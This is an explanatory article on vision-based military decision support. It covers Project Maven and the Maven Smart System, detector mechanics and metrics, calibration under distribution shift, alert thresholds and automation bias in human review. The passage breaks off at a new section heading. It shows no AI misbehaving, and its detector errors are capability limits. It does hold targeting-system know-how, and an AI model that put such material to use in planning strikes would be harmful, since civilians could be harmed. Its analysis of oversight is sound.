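# Computer vision in military decision support: human oversight, display design and automation bias under time pressure

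## What vision-based decision support is and how militaries use it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Armed forces use it to search drone video, satellite pictures and vehicle cameras for things of military interest, such as a truck, a missile launcher or a person with a rifle. A trained model called a detector marks objects in an image and gives each one a label, which is the name of its class, such as "vehicle" or "person". A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. The detector and the software around it form such a system when a person uses the labels to decide what to do.

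*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the output of decision support software into description, such as flagging a tank, prediction, such as forecasting where enemy troops will move, and recommendation, which means proposing an action. A detector alone only describes, but larger platforms build predictions and recommendations on its output. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that these tools do not "make" decisions but often heavily influence the people who do.

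### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

After someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets with no further human input. It need not contain any AI (some classifications include landmines). If it does, it may use the same kind of detector as a decision-support system, with the same flaws. If the detector mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, an autonomous weapon may fire on the bus, whereas a decision-support system's mistake can cause harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the weapon's risk direct and the support system's risk indirect.

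Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also enter targeting at different points. Blanchard and Bruun divide the process into four phases: setting objectives, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third phase, while decision-support systems are used in several, so they can influence a strike long before anyone gives the order to fire.

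In practice, the line between decision support and autonomous weapons can blur, depending a good deal on how people use the system. Militaries usually put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output before it leads to action. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person can end up passively approving whatever the system recommends. If an officer accepts every recommendation after a glance, the system works much like an autonomous weapon, even though it still formally counts as decision support.

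### The gunner and the targeting cell

Two settings show how differently the same technology can bear on a decision.

In one form of vision-based decision support, a gunner in an armoured vehicle watches video from a camera on the weapon, and a detector draws labelled boxes around objects in the video. The gunner may have only seconds to judge a label, but can see the same scene the detector processes and is also the person who fires the weapon.

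The other setting is a targeting cell, the staff who find, check and nominate targets for a commander's approval. They work in a headquarters, perhaps hundreds of kilometres from the target, and review detections from drones and satellites. They can compare a detection with other intelligence, ask a colleague, or wait for another satellite pass, but they may not have time to do this for every detection because there can be thousands. The person who checks a detection's label does not fire the weapon and may never learn whether the label was right.

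### Project Maven

The best-documented targeting-cell system comes from Project Maven, an American programme. In 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. This account comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

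During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage was never seen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Cameron Stanley, who once led Maven and now heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said of people doing this work, "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The original case for Maven was therefore partly about human error. Software would watch the footage, and people would judge its output. Stanley's remarks don't show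 whether people judge that output any more attentively than they watched raw video.

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

The name "Maven" now covers two rather different things, one of which is a set of detection models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping for the US government, took over these models in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that find and identify objects in imagery and video and feed their detections to "multiple other platforms". NGA also credits Maven with helping to bring the models up to or past human performance, but gives no figures.

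The other is the Maven Smart System (MSS), Palantir's software platform. MSS takes in detections from the NGA models and other sources, combines them with other data and shows everything on a shared map. The split matters for oversight because a wrong label on an MSS screen may come from a model that a different organisation trained, and improving the display will not fix that model.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, did much to shape MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 MSS had become central to how the corps handled targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and sat beside the soldiers during the exercises, which began as simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets.

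### From a yellow box to a strike order

In 2024 the MSS installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Besides drone video and satellite imagery, MSS handles radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions and supplies of friendly forces.

In public demonstrations and CSIS's account, the process runs roughly as follows. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in a drone or satellite feed, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst reviews the label. A user then selects the detection and moves it into a workflow, steps that Stanley summed up as "left click, right click, left click". The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike, and lists how long each would take, its distance and its fuel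 needs. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

In the Scarlet Dragon version of this process, as Probasco describes it, staff filter the candidates down to lawful targets, rank them, and send a request up the chain of command for approval. These steps are easy to miss in the demonstrations, which make the process look like one person's work.

Before MSS, Stanley said, staff did all this in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Probasco calls the manual process inefficient and error-prone, and copying data by hand surely leads to mistakes. But a hand-off also means another person sees the detection. A single interface can remove that second look along with the tedious work, unless the unit deliberately keeps it.

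Language models now also analyze the detections that vision systems produce. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said they can process thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, so a user may read a summary without having seen the images behind it. MSS first used Anthropic's Claude for this work, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had switched to other suppliers and MSS users were working with versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

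### Users, money and the move to a permanent programme

In May 2025, NGA's director said Maven had more than 20,000 active users across about 35 software tools (MeriTalk, 2025). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran. In the first 24 hours of that war, US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets. In October, the Marine Corps told its organisations at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

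These counts do not measure how many people review targets. The 2025 figure covers Maven tools in general, and the later figures do not separate people who review targets from people who use MSS to track supplies.

All US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run operations, were already using MSS by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NGA's part of Maven had become a "program of record", an approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, but MSS had not. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become one by the end of September and moved its oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. In his memo, he promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance.

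Probasco told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt aggressive for a programme that had grown so fast. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that in August the Pentagon had a new MSS director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, but an official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Eight days before the deadline, Harper reported Feinberg's instruction but did not report that it had been completed.

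Other armed forces have comparable tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, though these differ substantially from one another. NATO allies use MSS itself.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for MSS comes from Probasco, who reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later wrote that CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had jointly done the analysis, and dated the 20-person team to 2022.

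Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The brief is about how the Army got the software built, and it deliberately leaves out operational detail. "Match the performance" is hard to interpret because the brief doesn't specify how performance was measured. Probasco gives no rate of wrong identifications for either cell and no measure of civilian harm, so the finding is good evidence about the labour required but almost none about the quality of judgement. Scarlet Dragon could hardly have produced data on civilian harm, because its units fired at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a real war.

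It is unclear how much of the saving comes from computer vision. Cukor has said that before these tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures come from an interview remark, not a measurement, but if they are right, eliminating data gathering alone would shrink a cell of 2,000 to about 60, even without automated object detection.

CSIS also holds that MSS can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement, because people can validate the AI's labels on the platform. No one disputes that they can do this, but how well they do it at speed is disputed. Army leaders hope for units that can make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, which is one every 3.6 seconds across the whole unit.

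### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Analysts in a targeting cell show it when they start approving detections without opening the images, because the system has been right all week.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a gunner fires on a tractor because the box around it is labelled "armoured vehicle". An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst skips a satellite image with no yellow box on it and misses a launcher under the trees.

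*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite of automation bias: rejecting machine advice when the evidence supports following it. A gunner who sees one absurd label might ignore correct ones later.

*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy in the current situation. A cell might rely on its detector in clear desert light but go back to checking every frame by eye in snow. Operators in the 18th Airborne Corps did something similar when they switched off algorithms after noticing that accuracy had dropped. Probasco suggests that their early distrust of the software had developed into justified scepticism.

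To show that a mistake came from automation bias, an investigator has to know how accurate the system was in those conditions and what the person could have seen without it. Suppose a detector's labels are right 95 times in 100 and a gunner looking at the same picture cannot do better. The gunner should follow the labels and will still be wrong five times in 100. Those errors would not be evidence of automation bias, because the gunner relied on the labels no more than their accuracy warranted.

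Organisations can also rely too heavily on a tool. CSET warned commanders in April 2025 that this may happen when a unit finds a tool easy to use, especially in extreme situations, when tolerance for risk is high.

### The links from image to decision

An error can enter, or someone can catch it, at each of these points:

1. A sensor records the scene, from some angle and distance and in some weather.
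2. The detector marks objects and gives each a label and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold and either shows the detection or drops it.
4. The display draws the eye to the detection with a cue, such as a box or an arrow.
5. The gunner or analyst accepts the label, rejects it or looks further.
6. In a targeting cell, other staff check the nomination and a commander approves or refuses it. A gunner may have nobody in this place.

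## How a detector turns an image into a label, and where it errs

The yellow box on a Maven screen is the result of a series of calculations that takes a fraction of a second. People set most of the rules for those calculations long before the image arrived, when they chose the training pictures, the list of classes and the threshold.

### From pixels to a box

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour camera records three numbers for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue), and a thermal camera records one, for heat. The software usually resizes the frame before detection, often to 640 by 640 pixels.

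The grid then passes through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with adjustable settings called weights. During training, developers adjust the weights until the output matches the boxes and class names that people have added to thousands of example images. Roughly, the early calculations pick out edges and patches, and the later ones respond to larger shapes such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which first appeared in 2016, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass over the whole image. This made detection fast enough for live video.

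The network produces thousands of candidate boxes, most of them worthless. Each has a position, a size and a confidence score for every class on the model's list. A single truck may collect a dozen overlapping boxes, so the next step removes duplicates. In the usual method, non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with whatever remains. If two trucks stand close together, the software can delete the second one as a duplicate of the first. (Some newer designs, including YOLOv10 and the DETR family, learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.)

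The software then drops every box whose score falls below the threshold. In video, a tracker uses position and predicted movement to link the boxes from one frame to the next, so the truck keeps one identity as it moves. Tracking steadies the display and can follow the truck through a few frames in which a tree hides it. It can also make a wrong label look reliable. Thirty "truck" labels in a row are not independent evidence, because the same model processed the same object from nearly the same angle each time.

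Finally, the screen shows the box with its top-scoring class. If the scores are 0.48 for "truck" and 0.45 for "armoured vehicle", the user sees only "truck", unless the designers chose to show more.

### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew on the same images. The two rarely match exactly, so testers need a rule for how close is close enough. The standard measure is *intersection over union*, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels long and 20 high, and the detector's box sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000 pixels in total. The ratio is 0.6, which counts as a hit under the common cut-off of 0.5 but as an error under a stricter one of 0.75.

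*Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it finds. For example, a detector might draw six boxes on an image that contains five real vehicles. The table lists these boxes from highest to lowest score and gives the precision and recall that result from setting the threshold just below each score.

| Score | Real vehicle? | Precision | Recall |
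|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.80 | no | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.70 | yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.55 | no | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.40 | yes | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

With the threshold at 0.85, the display marks two of the five vehicles and gives no false alarms. At 0.35, it marks four vehicles and gives two false alarms. No threshold would reveal the fifth vehicle, because the detector never drew a box around it.

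*Average precision* (AP) summarises the table in one number, so testers can compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. In its simplest form, AP is the sum of the precision at each row where the detector found a new vehicle, divided by the number of real vehicles, with zero for any vehicle it never found: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5, or about 0.68. Researchers often average AP over all classes and call the result mAP. "AP50" means that they used the 0.5 overlap cut-off. A stricter version averages over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes that are in roughly the right place but fit badly also lower the score.

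An AP of 68 percent therefore doesn't mean that 68 percent of the boxes are right. It also isn't "accuracy" in the everyday sense, the share of all judgements that are correct, because a detector makes no countable judgement about each empty patch of ground. When an official or a newspaper gives a detector's accuracy as a single percentage, that figure could be precision, recall or something else. The difference matters to the person at the screen, because low precision means many false alarms to reject, while low recall means the detector draws no box around many of the targets.

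### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.95 means a 95 percent chance that the label is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 labels with that score are right. The way the score is calculated doesn't guarantee calibration. Training raises scores for boxes that match the human labels and lowers them for boxes that don't, and the resulting scores can rank boxes sensibly but still all be far too high.

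Testers check calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. The figures below are invented and describe a detector trained on desert images and then run in snow.

| Average stated confidence | Detections in each test | Right in desert | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54% | 30% |
| 75% | 100 | 76% | 42% |
| 95% | 200 | 94% | 60% |

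The scores are off by one percentage point in the desert but by 25, 33 and 35 points in snow. Weighting the snow gaps by the number of detections gives an *expected calibration error* of 32 points. Developers can correct a model's scores with a simple rescaling, but they fit the correction to a particular set of images, so it may fail along with the model when the images change.

Real measurements have shown something close to the snow column, though for crops instead of vehicles. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a satellite model, trained on American fields, across three continents. Its overall accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.402 as the test regions became less like the training data. When the researchers fed it images from the wrong part of the year, accuracy fell sharply while average confidence stayed high, and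 calibration error rose in seven of eight comparisons. Running the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off gave a better warning, because its output became more uncertain in all eight. A military system could in principle compute something similar, but it would have to run the model several times per image.

If a detector is well calibrated, 95 in 100 boxes scored 0.95 for "armoured vehicle" contain an armoured vehicle as the annotators understood the term. The score is still not the probability that the object is a lawful target, because it doesn't account for whose vehicle it is or whether the crew is surrendering. The proportion of correct boxes also depends on how common real armoured vehicles are among the objects in view, which the next section discusses.

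### Too few pixels

An ordinary car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 wide. In an aerial photograph where each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, it takes up about 36 by 14 pixels. In a satellite image at 50 centimetres per pixel, it takes up roughly 9 by 4. Resizing the image reduces this further. If the software shrinks a video frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, every object loses two-thirds of its length in pixels. Developers can instead cut the frame into tiles and process each at full resolution, but this takes more computation per frame.

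The most useful published test on military vehicles comes from a European defence project. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran six generations of YOLO and two DETR-family detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The footage shows people, cars, vans, T-72 tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled howitzers, some of them behind trees, in rain or in snow. It is not public, so none of the models could have trained on it. The best detector, RT-DETR, approached an average precision (AP) of 30 percent on both aerial and ground footage.

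All the models performed poorly on small objects seen from above. Extra training on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities, improved results on the aerial footage but worsened them on the ground footage. The comparison between the two views is limited, though, because all the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so landscape and weather differed as well as height.

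The 30 percent figure comes from off-the-shelf civilian models, so it shows how little civilian training carries over to military images, not how well a fielded military detector performs. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, but such images are scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images, whereas MS COCO, the civilian collection on which most of the detectors in the European test were trained, has 328,000. The 1,700 images are used for both training and testing, which tends to inflate a detector's results because the test images resemble the ones it learned from.

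### A closed list of classes

A conventional detector can only assign classes from the list it trained on. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues write that the system classifies an object provided that the object exists in its digital library. If it doesn't, the software either draws no box or assigns the nearest class it has. An operator who knows only the label cannot tell a confident identification from a nearest match.

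In the European test, the researchers merged all classes into "person" and "vehicle" because MS COCO has classes for buses, trucks and boats but none for tanks. Labelling a T-72 a "bus" therefore counted as correct. The AP of nearly 30 percent is for finding vehicles of any kind, and a test that required the model to tell a tank from a bus would have been harder.

Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors let the user type in a class name instead of relying on a fixed list. They learn from captioned pictures, few of which show the ground from above. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, found such models unsatisfactory on aerial images and reported that their own adapted detectors outperformed them by more than 50 percent on AP50.

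Training on a longer list of categories also helps. *LEVIRDet* (2026) presents a detector trained on 159 categories of objects in overhead imagery and then tested on outside datasets without further training. On one of these, AOSD, it reached an mAP of 54.6, against 11.8 to 37.0 for competing detectors. The broader training data brought a large gain, but the detector is still well short of reliable on images from a new source.

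### New terrain, snow and the wrong season

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. Maven is the clearest military example. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that its models eventually became good enough in desert conditions, where most of the early drone footage was shot. She said accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were unfamiliar. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, reports that the drop was from a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan.

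In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models, after which the scores began to recover. This took time that a force may not have in the opening days of a war. Training a single model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review, and the team narrowed more than 1,500 models to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

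Neither account defines "success rate" or "detection score", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern is easier to trust because civilian researchers keep finding it under controlled conditions. Fang and colleagues, some of whom work for the US Army's research laboratory, built vehicle datasets from New Zealand and Utah. They matched the resolution at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so the remaining differences were in things like light, roads, buildings and vehicles. Generating artificial training images in the style of the new region improved AP50 by 4 to 23 percent over a detector trained only on the old one. This gain roughly indicates how much performance was lost from the change of place.

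Buildings show the same effect. *FOTBCD* (2026) trained models to find changes between two aerial photographs, such as a new or demolished house, using images from a few places. On a more geographically varied dataset covering France on a national scale, the areas the models marked overlapped with the real changes by only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models trained on the French data scored 0.70 on one of the two narrower datasets but only 0.30 on the other. More varied training data therefore helped on only one of them, which makes it hard to know in advance whether a model will work well in a new place.

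Even large models trained on vast archives of satellite images can perform much worse in unseen regions. *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) summarises tests on the EarthShift benchmark in which performance dropped sharply in such regions, and specialised Earth-observation models held up no better than general vision models or models trained from scratch for the task. Popular test sets can also make the cause of a failure hard to identify. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that DOTAv2, a standard aerial benchmark, over-represents certain places and periods. If most of the snowy images also come from one country and one sensor, a low score on them could be due to the country or the sensor rather than the snow.

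The sensor can also change. Since 2023 the Pentagon has gathered many images of Chinese ships, and Manson says a model can now recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. But some of these models run on drone boats with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. She says accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

Distribution shift does not itself trigger a warning to the human reviewer. The boxes look the same in snow as in sand. If the scores also stay high, as they did for the crop model, an analyst who learned to trust the system last month cannot tell from the screen that it is now performing worse.

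### Look-alikes, wrecks and decoys

Detectors make some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. In Somalia in 2017, early Maven models labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan a year later, the software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. These mistakes are comparatively harmless because anyone who opens the image can see them. Labelling a tractor under a tarpaulin as "artillery" is more dangerous, because the image may also be ambiguous to the reviewer, who may then rely on the label to decide.

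The number of false detections also matters, because someone has to reject each one. The Economist's review reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, which comes to 1,000 over an area ten kilometres by ten.

Maven's models could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. A reviewer might accept "tank" as a correct label for either, but a commander needs to know which tanks still work to judge whether the last strike succeeded or whether to fire a missile at another tank.

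Camouflage hides the features that a detector relies on, so it tends to cause misses. Decoys tend to cause false detections. A good inflatable tank looks like a real one, so a detector can work as trained and still produce a useless label. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things known to hinder Maven. It also reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. This seems to conflict with Manson's account of models that did best in the desert, and Airwars doesn't describe the test behind the figure. Both may be right, since desert terrain varies widely.

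Some detector errors come from the labels people put on images, and collecting more images will not fix them. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services as annotators. Their work was inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the imagery. Commercial firms replaced them, with varying success, and NGA later planned a labelling contract worth more than $700 million. Bad labels affect both the model and its evaluation, because developers train the model on them and testers use them to judge whether it was right.

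### Sixty percent against eighty-four

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time.

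It is unclear whether the 60 percent is recall, which would mean Maven missed four targets in ten, or precision, which would mean four boxes in ten were wrong. The summary doesn't specify the imagery or how long the analysts had to look at it. Manson said in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to judge its models partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84 percent probably reflects one unit's test and not an established standard. Most importantly, the figures are nearly three years old and describe models that the military has had good reason to replace, so citing them as Maven's current accuracy would be a mistake.

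The software has also done better than people in some cases. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a raid in which a Maven model found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. Both are single episodes that people remembered because the machine did well, and Kraus adds that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at the time of the raid. A model that marks nearly everything would also mark a person hiding in bushes. Still, detecting someone 39 seconds earlier could save a life, and comparing 60 with 84 doesn't account for that.

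Officials have since talked more about speed and process than about accuracy. AFCEA reported that at a 2024 conference, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a "C" and said that officials would welcome anything better. He was grading the whole platform, not the detection models. An NGA official told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a good year is how quickly the models run, and that delays had fallen by 80 percent in one year. Shorter delays are valuable to a gunner or a targeting cell, but they don't measure whether the models' detections are correct.

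NGA has also set up an accreditation scheme for computer-vision models, with formal criteria and a standard document describing each model, called a "model card". MeriTalk reported that the agency had accredited two models by May 2025, one of them from Maven. A year later, NGA was inviting companies into a 90-day version of the process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). If the cards report precision and recall by terrain, season and sensor, they would provide most of the information missing from the press figures. None of these announcements includes a score. NGA's claim of human-level performance may well hold for some objects in some conditions, but outsiders cannot check it.

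### Vision-language models on overhead imagery

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Unlike a detector, it has no fixed list of classes and can describe a scene. Language models already help Maven users interpret detections, and a vision-language model might also be able to check the detector's output.

The models do fairly well on simple questions. *RRS-10K* (2026) tests them on rare kinds of overhead imagery. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were right about 86 percent of the time when asked whether a given object was present. LLaVA, a much smaller and older model, scored 87 percent, which suggests that this question does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Counting was harder, and the best model scored 63.5 percent. *OmniEarth* (2026), which tested 19 models on 28 tasks using 9,295 images, also found limits in fine-grained understanding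 and robustness.

Locating the object has been harder still. *GeoSolver* (2026) tested whether models could draw a box around an object described in words. The commercial models' average overlap with the correct box was typically below 15 percent, so most of their boxes were in the wrong place. A model built for the task did far better. On one dataset, 68 percent of its boxes overlapped the correct ones by at least 75 percent. The weakness therefore seems to come from a lack of suitable training, not from the approach itself. General models have also advanced quickly since these tests (the commercial ones in *GeoSolver* include Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what the newest models can do.

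Combining detectors with vision-language models is promising. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) drew a YOLO detector's boxes on images before passing them to LLaVA, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the models' counting errors fell by 48 percent on average. The boxes helped most when the images were degraded. However, a language model that uses the detector's boxes does not give a targeting cell an independent second opinion, and its summary may present a false detection as a fact about the scene.

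### What a correct label leaves open

Even if the detector is right, the score is well calibrated and the box fits perfectly, the operator knows only that there is a vehicle or a person at a certain place. Under the law of war, combatants may not deliberately attack civilians. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this the principle of discrimination and say that the other rules for using force depend on it. Their example classes for vision AI are "building", "vehicle" and "person", and "person" covers both civilians and enemy soldiers.

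A more specific class gives better evidence of intent and status but does not settle either. A person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a shepherd guarding his animals. A soldier trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, though his uniform and perhaps his weapon look the same as before. A pickup truck may carry ammunition one day and a family the next. A patient observer with good video can see some of these differences, and a model could learn to recognise certain gestures or patterns of movement. But intent and status often depend on facts outside the frame, such as who owns the truck or what was said in an intercepted call.

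Even if the facts are clear, commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the attack, a judgement they cannot read from an image. The same correctly labelled launcher may be a lawful target in an empty field and an unlawful one beside a crowded clinic.

Maven's map supplies some of the missing context by outlining schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, alongside the yellow boxes. The detector can't tell from an overhead view of a roof that a building is protected, so that information has to come from other records. An analyst who checks only whether a yellow box contains a building has not checked whether the records about that building are still accurate.

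## Alert thresholds, rare targets and what a human check adds

A detector's threshold determines which detections reach the analyst's screen. The usual tool for choosing it is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed from work on radar in the 1950s. The theory describes both the detector and the person who checks the alerts.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

A judgement about whether an object is a target has four possible outcomes. A *hit* is an alert for a real target, and a *miss* is a real target that gets no alert. A *false alarm* is an alert for a non-target, and a *correct rejection* is a non-target that gets no alert. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of targets that get an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that get one.

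Signal detection theory assumes that each object gives some amount of evidence of being a target. Targets give more on average, but some give less than some non-targets do. In the simplest version, the amounts for targets and non-targets form two bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the answer switches from no to yes, which for a detector is the threshold. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, lowering it does the opposite, and neither changes d′. Testers calculate d′ as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve.

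Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, so its d′ is 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. If the bell curves hold, the same detector would perform like this at other thresholds:

| Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right | Best setting if one miss costs as much as |
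|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,550 | 6% | 890 false alarms |
| 97 | 720 | 12% | 200 false alarms |
| 90 | 198 | 31% | 27 false alarms |
| 80 | 63 | 56% | 6 false alarms |
| 70 | 24 | 74% | 2 false alarms |

Going from 90 launchers to 97 costs about 75 extra false alarms for each launcher gained. Whether that is worth it depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. If correct answers cost nothing, the best rule is to flag an object when the evidence favours "target" by more than

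(non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Here there are 99 other vehicles for every launcher. If a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence has to favour "launcher" by 99 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 to 1, to justify an alert. This is the threshold in the middle row.

The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate. A missed launcher may fire on a city. A false alarm may take up half a minute of an analyst's time, or it may lead to a family's death if nobody catches it. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how good the review is, and a low threshold that makes sense with careful reviewers can be reckless when reviewers are hurried.

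The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector at the same threshold would give 9 true alerts and 200 false ones, so 4 percent of its alerts would be right. In a test where half the vehicles were launchers, 98 percent would be right.

Breast screening provides real data at a base rate close to that of the launchers. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an AI model on 114,229 past mammograms, 0.76 percent of which came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They asked what would happen if radiologists never saw the low-scoring images. One threshold would have removed 75 percent of the workload, including 223 of the 864 cancers. A lower one would have removed 36 percent, including 49 cancers. Even at the higher threshold, almost 98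 percent of the images left for the radiologists came from women without cancer.

### What the reviewer adds

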